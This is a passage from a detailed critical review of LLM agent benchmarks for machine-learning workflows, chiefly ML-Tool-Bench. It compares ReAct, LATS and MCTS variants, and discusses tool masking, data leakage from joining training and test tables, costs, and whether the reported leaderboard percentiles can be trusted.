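The benefit probably also depends on the model. In Babu and Iyer's experiment, showing only the next tool raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, though it used 93% fewer tokens when shown only the next tool. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might gain much less from masking. But ML-Tool-Bench's workflows are far longer than Babu and Iyer's tasks, so even a strong model might gain something.

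### What changes when the agent gets a plan

The usual order of work in building a predictive model is well known, so giving it to an agent is sensible engineering. But the score then reflects the plan as well as the agent. Chittepu and colleagues present the coordination of 20 or more dependent calls as the main difficulty of their benchmark. Hierarchical MCTS is given much of that coordination in advance, though its agent still has to decide which features to create and which models to try. When it beats ReAct, part of the reason may be that it has more information, rather than a better way of searching.

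ReAct also starts with part of a plan, because the task description for every method includes instructions to load and clean the data and engineer features before fitting models. The description also includes instructions to join the two tables before preprocessing and split them afterward.

A fixed plan also rules out some reasonable workflows. XGBoost and LightGBM can handle missing values themselves, so an analyst might leave the gaps alone, but an agent that did so would never pass the cleaning check. Analysts also go back and try new features when a model scores poorly. Hierarchical MCTS can carry several sets of features forward to the modelling stage, but the agent creates them all before it has seen a model's score. By the time it has a score, masking has hidden the feature-engineering tools.

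### Joining the training and test data

The third subtask goes against standard machine-learning advice. Chittepu and colleagues tell agents to join the training and test tables before preprocessing "to ensure consistent transformations", which makes sense given their tools. `label_encode` takes one table and, in a single call, chooses a number for each category and replaces the text with it. If the agent encoded the two tables separately and one had no passengers from Earth, Mars could get a different number in each. Standard libraries avoid this by learning the encoding from the training data and applying it unchanged to the test data. ML-Tool-Bench's encoding and scaling tools don't separate these two steps, so joining the tables is the easiest way to keep the transformations consistent.

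If the agent fills missing ages with the median of the joined table, it causes data leakage, because the training data then depend slightly on the passengers in the test set. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), which describes software that finds such errors in code, calls this preprocessing leakage. The standard fix is to split the data before preprocessing it.

How much the leak matters depends on what the agent computes from the joined data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same workflow on eight data sets, with three kinds of model and five random splits. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Filling missing values with the median of all rows changed AUC by −0.11 percentage points on average, and scaling with all rows changed it by −0.01. Neither effect was significant.

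The result was very different when the preprocessing used the target. Sharma added a column of random categories and replaced each category with its average target value. Computing the averages before the split raised the AUC by 2.42 points, even though the column contained no information, because the features then included target values from the test rows. The effect was largest for rare categories, where a single row's target value makes up much of the average.

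Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found much the same on 2,047 data sets. Fitting scalers or encoders to all the data changed the AUC by at most 0.005, while choosing among several models by their test scores inflated it by 0.040.

An agent in ML-Tool-Bench never has the labels for the test rows, so joining the training and test tables can't reveal them. The test rows are also a random sample from the same data as the training rows. Cleaning and scaling the two tables together therefore probably has very little effect on the benchmark's scores.

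A more serious leak can occur within the training data. If an agent used `create_group_aggregation` to compute the share of transported passengers in each group of cabins, each passenger's own label would be part of one of their features. The cross-validation score would be too high, and MCTS-Shaped would favour the leaky branch because it bases its modelling reward on that score. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes this kind of failure on the same competition. Its agent wrote code that built features from `Transported` and then did poorly on the test data, which lacks that column. MLE-STAR includes a separate leakage checker to correct such code, but none of ML-Tool-Bench's ten checks, as described, would catch the problem.

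Joined data is acceptable in competitions because the organisers give every entrant the test features, and the goal is to predict those rows. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, reimplemented expert solutions to ten Kaggle competitions. In six of them, the experts used the test features to prepare their data, for example to count how often each value occurs. Two of the six, Porto Seguro and Santander Customer Transaction, are also in ML-Tool-Bench. The instruction to join the tables is therefore consistent with what good competitors do.

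A deployed system usually can't work this way. When a bank scores a new customer, it can't combine that customer's data with data on people who will apply next week, so it has to store the medians and category codes from training and apply them to each new case. ML-Tool-Bench has a tool that saves the fitted model, but its published list has none that saves these values, which are also needed to make predictions for new customers.

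Including the new rows in preprocessing can be reasonable, for example when a company scores all its customers once a month and can retrain its model each time. Even then, the small effects Sharma measured may not hold, because they come from random splits, and Sharma warns against extending them to data that change over time.

Better tools could prevent some of these errors. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes a library whose fitting function rejects any data that didn't come from the library's own splitting function. An agent with these tools couldn't fit a model to a table that it had joined, cleaned and split by other means. The library can't detect changes made before its own split, but a benchmark built on such tools would at least push agents toward workflows that also work outside competitions.

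### Benchmarks that add unnecessary tools

Some benchmarks make choosing tools harder by adding distractors, which are tools that the task doesn't need. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 178 tasks. (MCP-AgentBench, which leaves out stateful servers, is a different benchmark.) For each task, the harness mixes the correct tools with enough distractors to make a list of, say, 20 or 30 tools. To complete the task, the agent has to make exactly the calls in the reference solution, though their order doesn't matter for the basic score.

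Longer tool lists only slightly lowered the scores of the three models tested. The number of calls a task needed made a much bigger difference. On everyday tasks with 20 tools listed, 11 models averaged about 90% when one call was enough and about 50% when the task needed several. Longer lists may have had little effect because some of the extra tools had nothing to do with the task and were easy to ignore.

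A single closely related tool can do more damage. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses 500 questions that models can nearly always answer without tools. Adding one related but unnecessary tool cut the answer rate of six models from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so listing the tool was evidently enough to often stop the model from answering. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but it also made models less likely to use the tool when they needed it. Better prompts might therefore provide some of the benefit of masking.

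PHMForge adds two to four distractor tools to each scenario. In its Tools-Provided mode, the agent sees these along with the three to seven tools it needs, for a total of 5 to 11 from a catalogue of 39. This is already strong masking, but the list stays the same for the whole task. Li and colleagues report that removing the distractors raised Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate by 12.4 points. Many of the errors with distractors came from matching words, such as calling `weather_data_loader` whenever a request mentioned environmental conditions.

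The Unknown-Tools mode gives the agent only the request, so the agent has to find suitable tools in the full catalogue and work out which data set to load. Li and colleagues report a drop of 21.3 points in connection with this mode, from 74.6% to 53.3%. But their appendix describes a comparison between having the data in the prompt and having to find and load them. The causes of failure it lists are choosing the wrong data set (18%), getting the file path wrong (23%) and extracting the wrong features (16%). None of these is a wrong choice of tool, and the paper gives no separate figure for the effect of having to find tools.

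The 21.3-point difference is hard to interpret even as the effect of having to find data. Both completion rates are below the 80.8% that the same agent and model achieved on the full benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain why. It is also unclear whether both rates come from the same scenarios. About 45% of PHMForge's scenarios include their data, and if the comparison is between those and the rest, one group may simply contain harder tasks. A cleaner test would always put the data in the prompt and run the same scenarios with three tool lists: only the necessary tools, those tools plus distractors, and all 39 tools.

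## How do agents choose the next tool call, and which methods complete the workflow?

Chittepu and colleagues compare five ways for an agent to choose its next tool call. In all five, a language model reads the history of the run and proposes what to do. ReAct carries out the proposal and moves on. The other four are tree searches, which keep several proposals open and use scores to choose which to develop further. Checking each stage as the agent completes it nearly doubled the number of workflows that GPT-4.1-mini finished. GPT-4o, a larger model, finished almost as many with plain ReAct.

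### ReAct follows a single path

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent that could only act the option of writing down a thought. The agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions that affect the outside world and L is the set of all possible texts. A thought changes nothing outside the conversation, but it becomes part of the history that the model reads before its next choice. An agent can use thoughts to make a plan, note what a tool returned or work out why a call failed.

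When Yao and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-540B, thoughts raised accuracy by about two percentage points on each of two tests that required looking things up on Wikipedia. They also noticed a typical failure, in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The failed ReAct run with `apply_custom_function` looks similar. The agent repeated the call that had just failed, and the run ended after 12 tool calls without a fitted model.

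*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct works because of its thoughts. It attributes the gains on simulated household tasks to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task, and reports that small changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, can affect performance. This criticism has little bearing on ML-Tool-Bench, because the task prompt that Chittepu and colleagues print has no worked examples, and their ReAct agent gets only the task, the tools and the loop.

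A ReAct agent can recover from early mistakes by reading the data file again or returning to an older table in the scratchpad, so their claim that it can't is too strong. But the method doesn't make the agent do either, or stop it from ending the run too early.

### How a tree search picks a branch

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is best known from programs that play Go. In ML-Tool-Bench, each node of the tree is a state of the run, and each branch is a tool call or a piece of reasoning that leads to a new state. The standard method repeats four steps:

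1. **Selection:** start at the root and follow the most promising branches to a node that the search has not yet developed.
2. **Expansion:** add one or more next states to that node.
3. **Simulation, or rollout:** continue from a new state to the end of the task, or for a fixed number of steps, and record the reward.
4. **Backpropagation:** use the reward to update the average value of every node on the path back to the root.

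Selection has to balance branches that have done well so far against branches that the search has hardly tried. The usual formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For a node *s* with parent *p*:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average reward over visits to *s*, and N is the number of visits. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits *s* more often, and *w* sets its size. The search follows the branch with the highest total.

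Suppose an agent has joined its two tables and has two ways to fill in missing values. Branch A uses the median and has an average reward of 0.60 after seven visits. Branch B uses the most common value and has an average of 0.40 after two visits. The search has visited their parent ten times, and *w* is 1:

- UCT(A) = 0.60 + √(ln 10 / 7) = 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17
- UCT(B) = 0.40 + √(ln 10 / 2) = 0.40 + 1.07 = 1.47

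The search chooses B, even though A has done better so far, because two visits are too few to estimate B's value reliably. If the new visit earns 0.70, B's average rises to (2 × 0.40 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.50. If the next two visits each earn only 0.40, B's bonus shrinks enough for the search to return to A. With *w* below about 0.4, the search would have chosen A instead.

### Why this is really a best-first search

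In the game of Go, a program can simulate a game to the end with little computation, so it can estimate a position's value from many finished games. In a machine-learning workflow, each simulation, or rollout, would require more calls to the language model and usually fitting another model. Chittepu and colleagues found that even rollouts of three to five steps were too resource-intensive in all their experiments, so they score the new state without simulating further steps.

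This makes the method a best-first search. The program scores the states it has reached, adds the UCT bonus for less-visited branches, and continues from the state with the highest total. The score mostly reflects what the agent has done so far and contains little information about where a branch will lead.

For example, one branch might fill missing ages with the median and another with zero. Both pass the cleaning check, so they get the same reward, even if zeros lead to a worse model. Rollouts that reached the modelling stage would reveal the difference early. Without them, the search has to develop both branches until each has a fitted model before backpropagation can separate them. The search therefore depends heavily on a useful score for unfinished work, and the four tree searches differ mainly in how they produce one.

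| Method | How it scores a state | Written feedback when a stage fails |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No score | No |
| LATS | A language model rates the progress so far | No |
| MCTS-Outcome | Reward for a fitted model or a valid submission file | Yes |
| MCTS-Shaped | Reward for each of the ten stages, in order | Yes |
| Hierarchical MCTS | Check on whether the current subtask is complete | Yes |

### LATS uses a model's own ratings

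Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning*, introduced LATS. Their score for a new state combines two numbers:

V(s) = λ LM(s) + (1 − λ) SC(s)

LM(s) is a language model's rating of the trajectory so far. The self-consistency score, SC(s), is higher for actions the model proposes repeatedly when sampled several times from the same state. λ sets their relative weight. LATS then continues the run to its end. If the run fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read in later attempts.

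On 100 questions that required several Wikipedia lookups, GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly with LATS and 32% with ReAct. Taking the best of 50 ReAct attempts raised ReAct's score to only 38%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gap. LATS fell to 37% without the model's ratings, so most of its advantage over ReAct depended on them.

But the test environment also reported whether each answer was correct. A Kaggle agent gets no such confirmation, and the closest substitute is a cross-validation score. Chittepu and colleagues also dropped the self-consistency score and, apparently, the rollouts. They dropped the score because their agents usually proposed only a few distinct calls at each step. Their LATS results therefore apply to a reduced version of the method on a task with much weaker feedback.

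In a LATS failure printed by Chittepu and colleagues, one branch fitted a LightGBM model after 17 tool calls, but the rating model scored other branches higher and the search ended without a submission. They argue that ratings become inconsistent as the history grows longer and fills up with tables and models.

A search can also use ratings as a temporary guide. In *I-MCTS*, Liang and Wei (2025) have a language model estimate how good a machine-learning solution is before the program runs it. The search then gradually replaces the estimate with the measured score. They report a gain of six percentage points over strong open-source agents. The gain is for their whole system, which has other new parts, so it doesn't show how much this scoring method contributed. None of the five methods in ML-Tool-Bench combines ratings with measured results in this way.

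### Three ways to reward progress

MCTS-Outcome gives no reward until the agent has a fitted model or a valid submission, which takes nine calls in the minimal Spaceship Titanic chain. All the MCTS variants also subtract 0.1 for each level of the tree to discourage long runs that make no progress. In MCTS-Outcome, this penalty seems to steer the search away from progress. If the penalties add up along the path, a state one call away from a fitted model scores −0.8, while a state with a single loaded file scores −0.1. The search then favours going back to the beginning until some branch happens to reach a model.

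MCTS-Shaped fixes this by rewarding each of the ten stages described in the previous section. An agent with clean, encoded data scores higher than one that has only loaded its files, as long as the stage rewards are larger than the penalties. A trajectory can earn each reward only once, and only after completing the earlier stages, so the agent gains nothing from loading the same file repeatedly. A better cross-validation score increases the modelling reward.

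Hierarchical MCTS runs a separate search for each subtask. Every solution found within a depth limit becomes a starting point for the next subtask, and the run fails if a search finds none.

The method returns the solution with the highest value, but the paper doesn't explain clearly how that value reflects accuracy. Each subtask search only checks for completion. If the final value depended only on completion and depth, the search would favour the shortest workflow over the most accurate one. Accuracy evidently matters at some stage, because the successful run printed in the paper tried random forest, LightGBM and CatBoost and kept the best. The agent may be partly responsible for that choice, since it is instructed to continue modelling until it has the model it considers best.

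### The main results

Chittepu and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 15 competitions with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, 1,500 runs in total. Failed runs again count as 0. They took the median of the ten runs for each competition, then the median across competitions. The totals of valid runs below are sums of their consistency figures.

| Method | Valid runs out of 150, GPT-4o | Median percentile, GPT-4o | Valid runs out of 150, GPT-4.1-mini | Median percentile, GPT-4.1-mini |
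|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 91 | 0.58 | 54 | 0 |
| LATS | 99 | 7.17 | 41 | 0 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 85 | 7.12 | 29 | 0 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 96 | 9.36 | 100 | 14.43 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 101 | 17.10 | 105 | 16.32 |

The choice of method mattered much more for GPT-4.1-mini than for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-mini finished about a third of its workflows with ReAct and about two-thirds with MCTS-Shaped or Hierarchical MCTS, while GPT-4o finished between 57% and 67% with each of the five methods. The stage checks therefore brought the smaller model up to the level of the larger one but hardly helped the larger one finish more often.

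These totals don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that "ReAct and LATS fail to produce valid tool sequences". With GPT-4o, LATS produced slightly more valid runs than MCTS-Shaped. The median consistency figures, 0.6 for LATS and 0.8 for MCTS-Shaped, don't show this because MCTS-Shaped did very well on most competitions and very badly on several others. The problem with inconsistent ratings also seems much worse with GPT-4.1-mini, presumably because a weaker model judges progress less accurately.

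Hierarchical MCTS has a clearer lead in percentile rankings, though its median percentile of 17.10 means beating only about a sixth of the entries. In a separate comparison on six competitions, a version of ReAct that writes code did better than all five methods.

### Where the 16.52-point gain comes from

Chittepu and colleagues report that Hierarchical MCTS improves on ReAct by 16.52 percentile points with GPT-4o. This is the difference between the two medians, 17.10 − 0.58. A difference between medians can hide how often one method beats the other, so it is worth comparing them competition by competition:

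| Competition | ReAct | LATS | Hierarchical MCTS | Gain over ReAct | Gain over LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic | 39.54 | 0 | 62.55 | +23.01 | +62.55 |
| Santander customer value | 0.09 | 7.17 | 0.27 | +0.18 | −6.90 |
| New York taxi fares | 0 | 9.23 | 19.66 | +19.66 | +10.43 |
| New York taxi trip duration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beats per minute of songs | 0.51 | 52.63 | 100 | +99.49 | +47.37 |
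| Calorie expenditure | 0.16 | 13.43 | 14.47 | +14.31 | +1.04 |
| California housing | 0.58 | 0.65 | 17.10 | +16.52 | +16.45 |
| Used-car prices | 3.00 | 0 | 100 | +97.00 | +100 |
| Porto Seguro drivers | 0 | 5.34 | 0 | 0 | −5.34 |
| Costa Rican poverty | 50 | 0 | 100 | +50.00 | +100 |
| Forest cover | 0.84 | 23.32 | 0 | −0.84 | −23.32 |
| Santander transactions | 1.14 | 2.27 | 0 | −1.14 | −2.27 |
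| Poisonous mushrooms | 22.75 | 17.61 | 17.62 | −5.13 | +0.01 |
| Bank deposits | 8.64 | 27.50 | 26.37 | +17.73 | −1.13 |
| Bank churn | 0 | 22.93 | 3.47 | +3.47 | −19.46 |
| **Median** | **0.58** | **7.17** | **17.10** | **+14.31** | **+0.01** |

Hierarchical MCTS beats ReAct on ten competitions, ties on two and loses on three. The median of the paired differences is 14.31, fairly close to the reported gain of 16.52, which is the difference between the two methods' medians. California housing happens to be the median competition for both methods, so its paired difference is also 16.52. The result is still uncertain, because if the two methods were equally likely to win each untied competition, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time.

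Hierarchical MCTS has a reported gain of 9.93 points over LATS, but it wins on eight competitions, ties on one and loses on six, and the median paired difference is 0.01. These GPT-4o results give little reason, apart from cost, to prefer either method on a new competition. Against MCTS-Shaped, Hierarchical MCTS wins on six competitions, ties on five and loses on four, and the median paired difference is 0.

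The results are much clearer with GPT-4.1-mini. Hierarchical MCTS beats ReAct on 11 of the 15 competitions and LATS on 12, and ties the rest. The median paired difference is 10.12 against ReAct and 9.35 against LATS. Against MCTS-Shaped it is again 0, so dividing the work into separate searches adds little beyond rewarding each stage.

A percentile of 100 would mean beating every human entrant, which seems implausible for a routine tree-based model and may come from scoring the agents on different test rows. ReAct's median of 50 on Costa Rican poverty is misleading because five runs failed, counting as 0, and the other five all scored 100. Its successful runs there did as well as the typical Hierarchical MCTS run, but more of its runs failed.

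### What the methods cost

The paper gives costs for GPT-4.1-mini on the five competitions from the masking experiment, with ten runs on each. Dividing by the number of valid runs in that experiment gives the cost of one finished workflow:

| Method | Total cost of 50 runs | Valid runs | Cost per valid run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | $7.08 | 14 | $0.51 |
| LATS | $75.02 | 11 | $6.82 |
| MCTS-Outcome | $12.86 | 10 | $1.29 |
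| MCTS-Shaped | $18.59 | 30 | $0.62 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | $22.42 | 34 | $0.66 |

LATS has by far the highest cost per valid run, partly because the language model rereads the whole trajectory each time it rates a state. ReAct has the lowest, because its runs are cheap enough to make up for its frequent failures. One Hierarchical MCTS run costs about as much as three ReAct runs, so a fair comparison would let ReAct try three times and keep any valid submission. Chittepu and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison, though Zhou and colleagues did in their LATS experiments.

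The published figures allow a rough comparison between three ReAct attempts and one Hierarchical MCTS run. If ReAct finishes a competition with probability *p*, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. Averaged over the five competitions with GPT-4.1-mini, this gives 53%, compared with 68% for one Hierarchical MCTS run. ReAct never finished the taxi-fare task in that experiment, so retrying doesn't raise the estimate for that task. Over all 15 competitions with GPT-4o, three ReAct attempts would succeed about 84% of the time, compared with 67% for one Hierarchical MCTS run. The cost ratio may be different for GPT-4o, but retrying ReAct could well be better than a tree search if the aim is just to get a valid submission.

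Retrying probably wouldn't close the gap in accuracy. GPT-4o with ReAct finished at least nine of ten runs on five competitions, but its median percentile was 3 or lower on four of those five. One possible reason is that, in the printed runs, the successful ReAct run fitted only a CatBoost model, whereas Hierarchical MCTS compared several kinds of model.

### Search or written feedback?

The five methods differ in the feedback they give agents as well as in how they search. Only the MCTS agents get the messages about failed stages, though all agents see an error and the tool's documentation when a call fails. MCTS-Shaped might therefore beat ReAct because of the messages rather than the search.

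MCTS-Outcome provides some evidence on this because it gets the messages but no rewards for the early stages. It completed fewer workflows than ReAct with both models, and only 29 of 150 with GPT-4.1-mini. The messages alone are therefore not enough to make a tree search work, but they may still be useful, since a badly directed search could cancel out their benefit. Chittepu and colleagues write that the feedback helped agents produce valid trajectories, but they give no figures for this.

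The comparison between MCTS-Outcome and MCTS-Shaped is cleaner because both use the same prompts, messages and depth penalty but different rewards. Stage rewards raised the number of valid runs from 29 to 100 with GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 85 to 96 with GPT-4o. This is good evidence that stage rewards greatly improve tree search with a weak model, but it doesn't show whether tree search is needed at all. The missing experiment is ReAct with the same stage messages, which would cost little more to run than ordinary ReAct.

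Besides tool masking, hierarchical MCTS has the advantage of giving its agents separate instructions for each subtask. For example, the cleaning instructions include a warning that the target column may be empty for the test rows, which a ReAct agent has to discover for itself.

### PHMForge, newer models and reflection

In PHMForge, Li and colleagues tested newer models without a tree search. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the 99 maintenance tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%, a difference of 16 tasks from changing only the model. Both rates are below the 85% accuracy that, according to Li and colleagues, industrial studies typically require before an agent can work unsupervised.

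PHMForge's automated harness can't run Claude Code, so the researchers ran and scored Claude Code's tasks by hand under the same rules. This leaves more room for human error than the automatic scoring used for the other agents. The percentages also aren't comparable with ML-Tool-Bench's consistency figures, because PHMForge tasks are shorter and require a correct answer, whereas an ML-Tool-Bench run can count as valid even if it produces a very poor model.

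Li and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they review their own work. They compared ReAct with ReActXen, which adds a reflection loop, on 25 tasks with six open-weight models:

| Model | ReAct | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| An unnamed compact model | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small | 44.0% | 48.0% |
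| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 9.1% |

They conclude that reflection hurt most models because it led agents to invent tool calls more often than it corrected mistakes. But their figures show that three models did better with reflection and three did worse. Two of the declines are also doubtful. Llama 4 Maverick ran out of computing budget before finishing the cost and safety tasks with reflection. On the 20 tasks in the other three categories, it solved 16 both with and without reflection. Llama 3.3's score of 9.1% isn't possible on 25 tasks, so that run was probably incomplete too.

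That leaves four models with complete results. With reflection, GPT-OSS succeeded on three more tasks, the compact model and Mistral Small on one more each, and Mistral Medium on four fewer. That is a net gain of one task out of 100, so the experiment shows no clear benefit or harm. Tasks took much longer with reflection. For Mistral Medium, for example, the time per task rose from 49 to 134 seconds.

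The earlier LATS experiments suggest that reflection is more useful when feedback helps the agent work out what went wrong. On the Wikipedia questions, where the environment confirmed correct answers, removing reflection lowered accuracy from 63% to 58%. In a simulated online shop, Zhou and colleagues found that reflections were often too generic to help.

### Would the ranking hold for current models?

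GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) were already old when Chittepu and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. They excluded GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 because of the cost. Their budget for all the experiments was $5,000, and GPT-5.2 cost about 4.4 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini for input and 8.8 times as much for output.

A smaller test of GPT-5.2 would have been affordable. Running only ReAct and Hierarchical MCTS on all 15 competitions would have cost roughly $400 to $800, assuming the costs in the table above are typical and GPT-5.2 used the same number of tokens. Newer models may write longer reasoning, which would raise the cost, but leaving out LATS would have saved more than half the cost of the full comparison.

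As of December 2026, no one appears to have published ML-Tool-Bench results for newer models. The MLToolBench diagnostic suite from Yu and colleagues includes newer models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it has different tasks and tools, so its results can't substitute for them. The large differences between methods with GPT-4.1-mini mostly disappeared with GPT-4o, which suggests that stronger models need less help to finish a workflow. But two models are a weak basis for a prediction, and a tree search might still help a strong model find more accurate solutions.

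## What do the scores measure?

ML-Tool-Bench compares an agent's predictions with human entries on Kaggle. The MLToolBench diagnostic suite tests whether the agent improved on a simple starter program, and PHMForge tests whether it reached a known answer. In all three, an agent also loses points when it fails to finish. ML-Tool-Bench's percentiles are especially hard to interpret because of how they combine failures and accuracy.

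### From 2,000 test rows to a leaderboard percentile

Chittepu and colleagues randomly sample 10,000 rows from each competition's training data to keep the runs affordable. The agent learns from 8,000 of them, and its score on the competition's metric for the other 2,000 determines its leaderboard percentile.

The human entrants could train on all the data, while the agent had less, which probably lowers its percentile. Kaggle also scored the humans on different rows, which can raise or lower the agent's percentile because some rows are harder to predict than others. If a model is right 80% of the time in general, its accuracy on 2,000 random rows has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a score of 79% or 81% would be unsurprising. For root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), the standard error on the same number of rows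 is about 1.6% of its value, if the model's errors follow a normal distribution.

Differences this small can still change a percentile greatly when hundreds of teams have nearly the same score. A slightly easy set of test rows can then lift a mediocre model above all of them. This probably happens in the competition to predict songs' beats per minute. GPT-4o's median percentile there was 0.51 with ReAct and 100 with Hierarchical MCTS, even though both methods choose from the same few kinds of model.

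The choice of test rows matters less for comparing methods. Every method seems to be tested on the same 2,000 rows, so an easy sample would raise all their scores. The ranking of the methods could therefore be right even if the percentiles are far off.

### Why so many medians are 0

The median of ten runs is the average of the fifth and sixth results. Since failed runs count as 0, what it measures depends on how many runs failed:

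| Valid runs out of ten | What the median percentile shows |
|---|---|
| 10 | The average of the two middle runs |
| 8 | The average of the third- and fourth-worst valid runs |
| 6 | The average of the two worst valid runs |
| 5 | Half the percentile of the worst valid run |
| 4 or fewer | 0, however good the valid runs were |

The main experiment has 150 of these medians, one for each combination of two language models, five methods and 15 competitions. Of the 150, 63 are 0, and in 62 of those cases at least six runs failed. A median of 0 therefore almost always means that the agent didn't finish most of its runs.

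The one exception comes from the Costa Rican competition, in which the agent predicts households' poverty levels. With GPT-4o, ReAct and LATS each finished five of ten runs, but ReAct's median percentile is 50 and LATS's is 0. ReAct's 50 is the average of a 0 and a 100, so one more failed run would have made the median 0, and one more success like the others would have made it 100. For LATS, the worst valid run must have scored 0, but the other four could have scored anything.

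A run can count as valid and still score 0. In one MCTS-Outcome run on Spaceship Titanic, the agent made 42 tool calls and wrote a submission file whose shape didn't match the test data. Chittepu and colleagues present the run as a successful trajectory but give it a percentile of 0. Consistency therefore somewhat overstates how often an agent produces a usable submission.

When exactly five runs are valid, doubling the median gives the percentile of the worst one. This happened three times for ReAct with GPT-4.1-mini:

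| Competition | ReAct, median | ReAct, worst valid run | Hierarchical MCTS, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 6.23 | 12.46 | 16.32 |
| Bank deposits | 13.19 | 26.38 | 27.73 |
| Bank churn | 14.66 | 29.32 | 34.02 |

Hierarchical MCTS's median score is more than twice ReAct's on all three. But even ReAct's worst valid runs came within five points of the Hierarchical MCTS median, so most of the gap comes from runs that failed. On several competitions, though, ReAct with GPT-4o finished nearly all its runs and still scored close to 0, so failed runs don't explain most of the gap there.

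The benchmark could avoid the problem by reporting the share of valid runs separately from the median percentile of those runs. It already reports the share, and calculating the median requires no new runs.

### Do the percentiles match Kaggle's?

Chittepu and colleagues checked their percentiles on six competitions by giving GPT-4.1-mini the original training and test files and submitting its predictions to Kaggle. They found the same trends as before and concluded that the benchmark is a "reasonable proxy" for the real public leaderboard. The table below compares the two sets of results for the two best methods, with the number of valid runs out of ten in brackets.

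| Competition | Hierarchical MCTS, benchmark | Hierarchical MCTS, Kaggle | MCTS-Shaped, benchmark | MCTS-Shaped, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 62.11 (7) | 41.69 (6) |
| Beats per minute | 100 (8) | 0.19 (7) | 100 (10) | 5.03 (8) |
| Calorie expenditure | 14.43 (9) | 16.81 (6) | 14.43 (9) | 0 (3) |
| California housing | 21.59 (8) | 24.78 (8) | 21.59 (8) | 8.99 (5) |
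| Bank deposits | 27.73 (9) | 27.29 (6) | 27.24 (10) | 27.65 (10) |
| Bank churn | 34.02 (9) | 32.47 (8) | 31.57 (10) | 29.87 (10) |

For Hierarchical MCTS, the percentiles differ by less than four points on five of the six competitions. On Spaceship Titanic, they agree only because most runs failed both times, so that result can't be used to judge accuracy. On the beats-per-minute competition, the percentile falls from 100 to 0.19. The agent finished about as many runs as before, so failures can't explain the drop. Most likely, as suggested above, the benchmark's test rows happened to be slightly easier than Kaggle's.

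MCTS-Shaped's scores agree closely only on the two bank competitions, where every run was valid both times. Its drops on calorie expenditure and California housing are mostly due to failed runs. Only three calorie runs were valid, which forces the median to 0. Five housing runs were valid, so the worst of them had a percentile of about 18, not far below the benchmark's 21.59. It's unclear why the agent failed more often on the original files, but they may be large enough to slow tuning or exhaust the computer's memory.

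MCTS-Outcome changed in the opposite direction on Spaceship Titanic. Its valid runs increased from four to six, and its median percentile rose from 0 to 39.77.

Averaging over competitions makes the comparison more stable:

| Method | Valid runs out of 60, benchmark | Valid runs out of 60, Kaggle | Median percentile, benchmark | Median percentile, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-Shaped | 54 | 42 | 29.41 | 18.32 |
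| Hierarchical MCTS | 45 | 39 | 24.66 | 20.80 |
| ReAct | 28 | 21 | 8.75 | 0 |
| LATS | 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 13 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

MCTS-Shaped and Hierarchical MCTS are well ahead of the other three methods in both settings, and the order by valid runs is the same in both. The top two methods by percentile swap places between the settings, so the 1.89-point lead that Chittepu and colleagues report for Hierarchical MCTS over MCTS-Shaped across all 15 competitions is too small to rely on.

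Individual percentiles are unreliable, especially the very high ones. The only two medians of 100 that were checked against Kaggle's own scores fell to 0.19 and 5.03. Hierarchical MCTS with GPT-4o also has medians of 100 on used-car prices and Costa Rican poverty, but nobody has checked those.

These doubtful values affect the benchmark's main result. If the 100 for beats per minute with GPT-4o were actually close to 0, the method's median across competitions would fall from 17.10 to 14.47. In the worst case, where all three doubtful scores were close to 0, the median would fall to 0.27 and the reported 16.52-point gain over ReAct would disappear. The official submissions support the advantage of Hierarchical MCTS with GPT-4.1-mini, but the size of the gain with GPT-4o depends on at least some of these implausible scores being roughly right.

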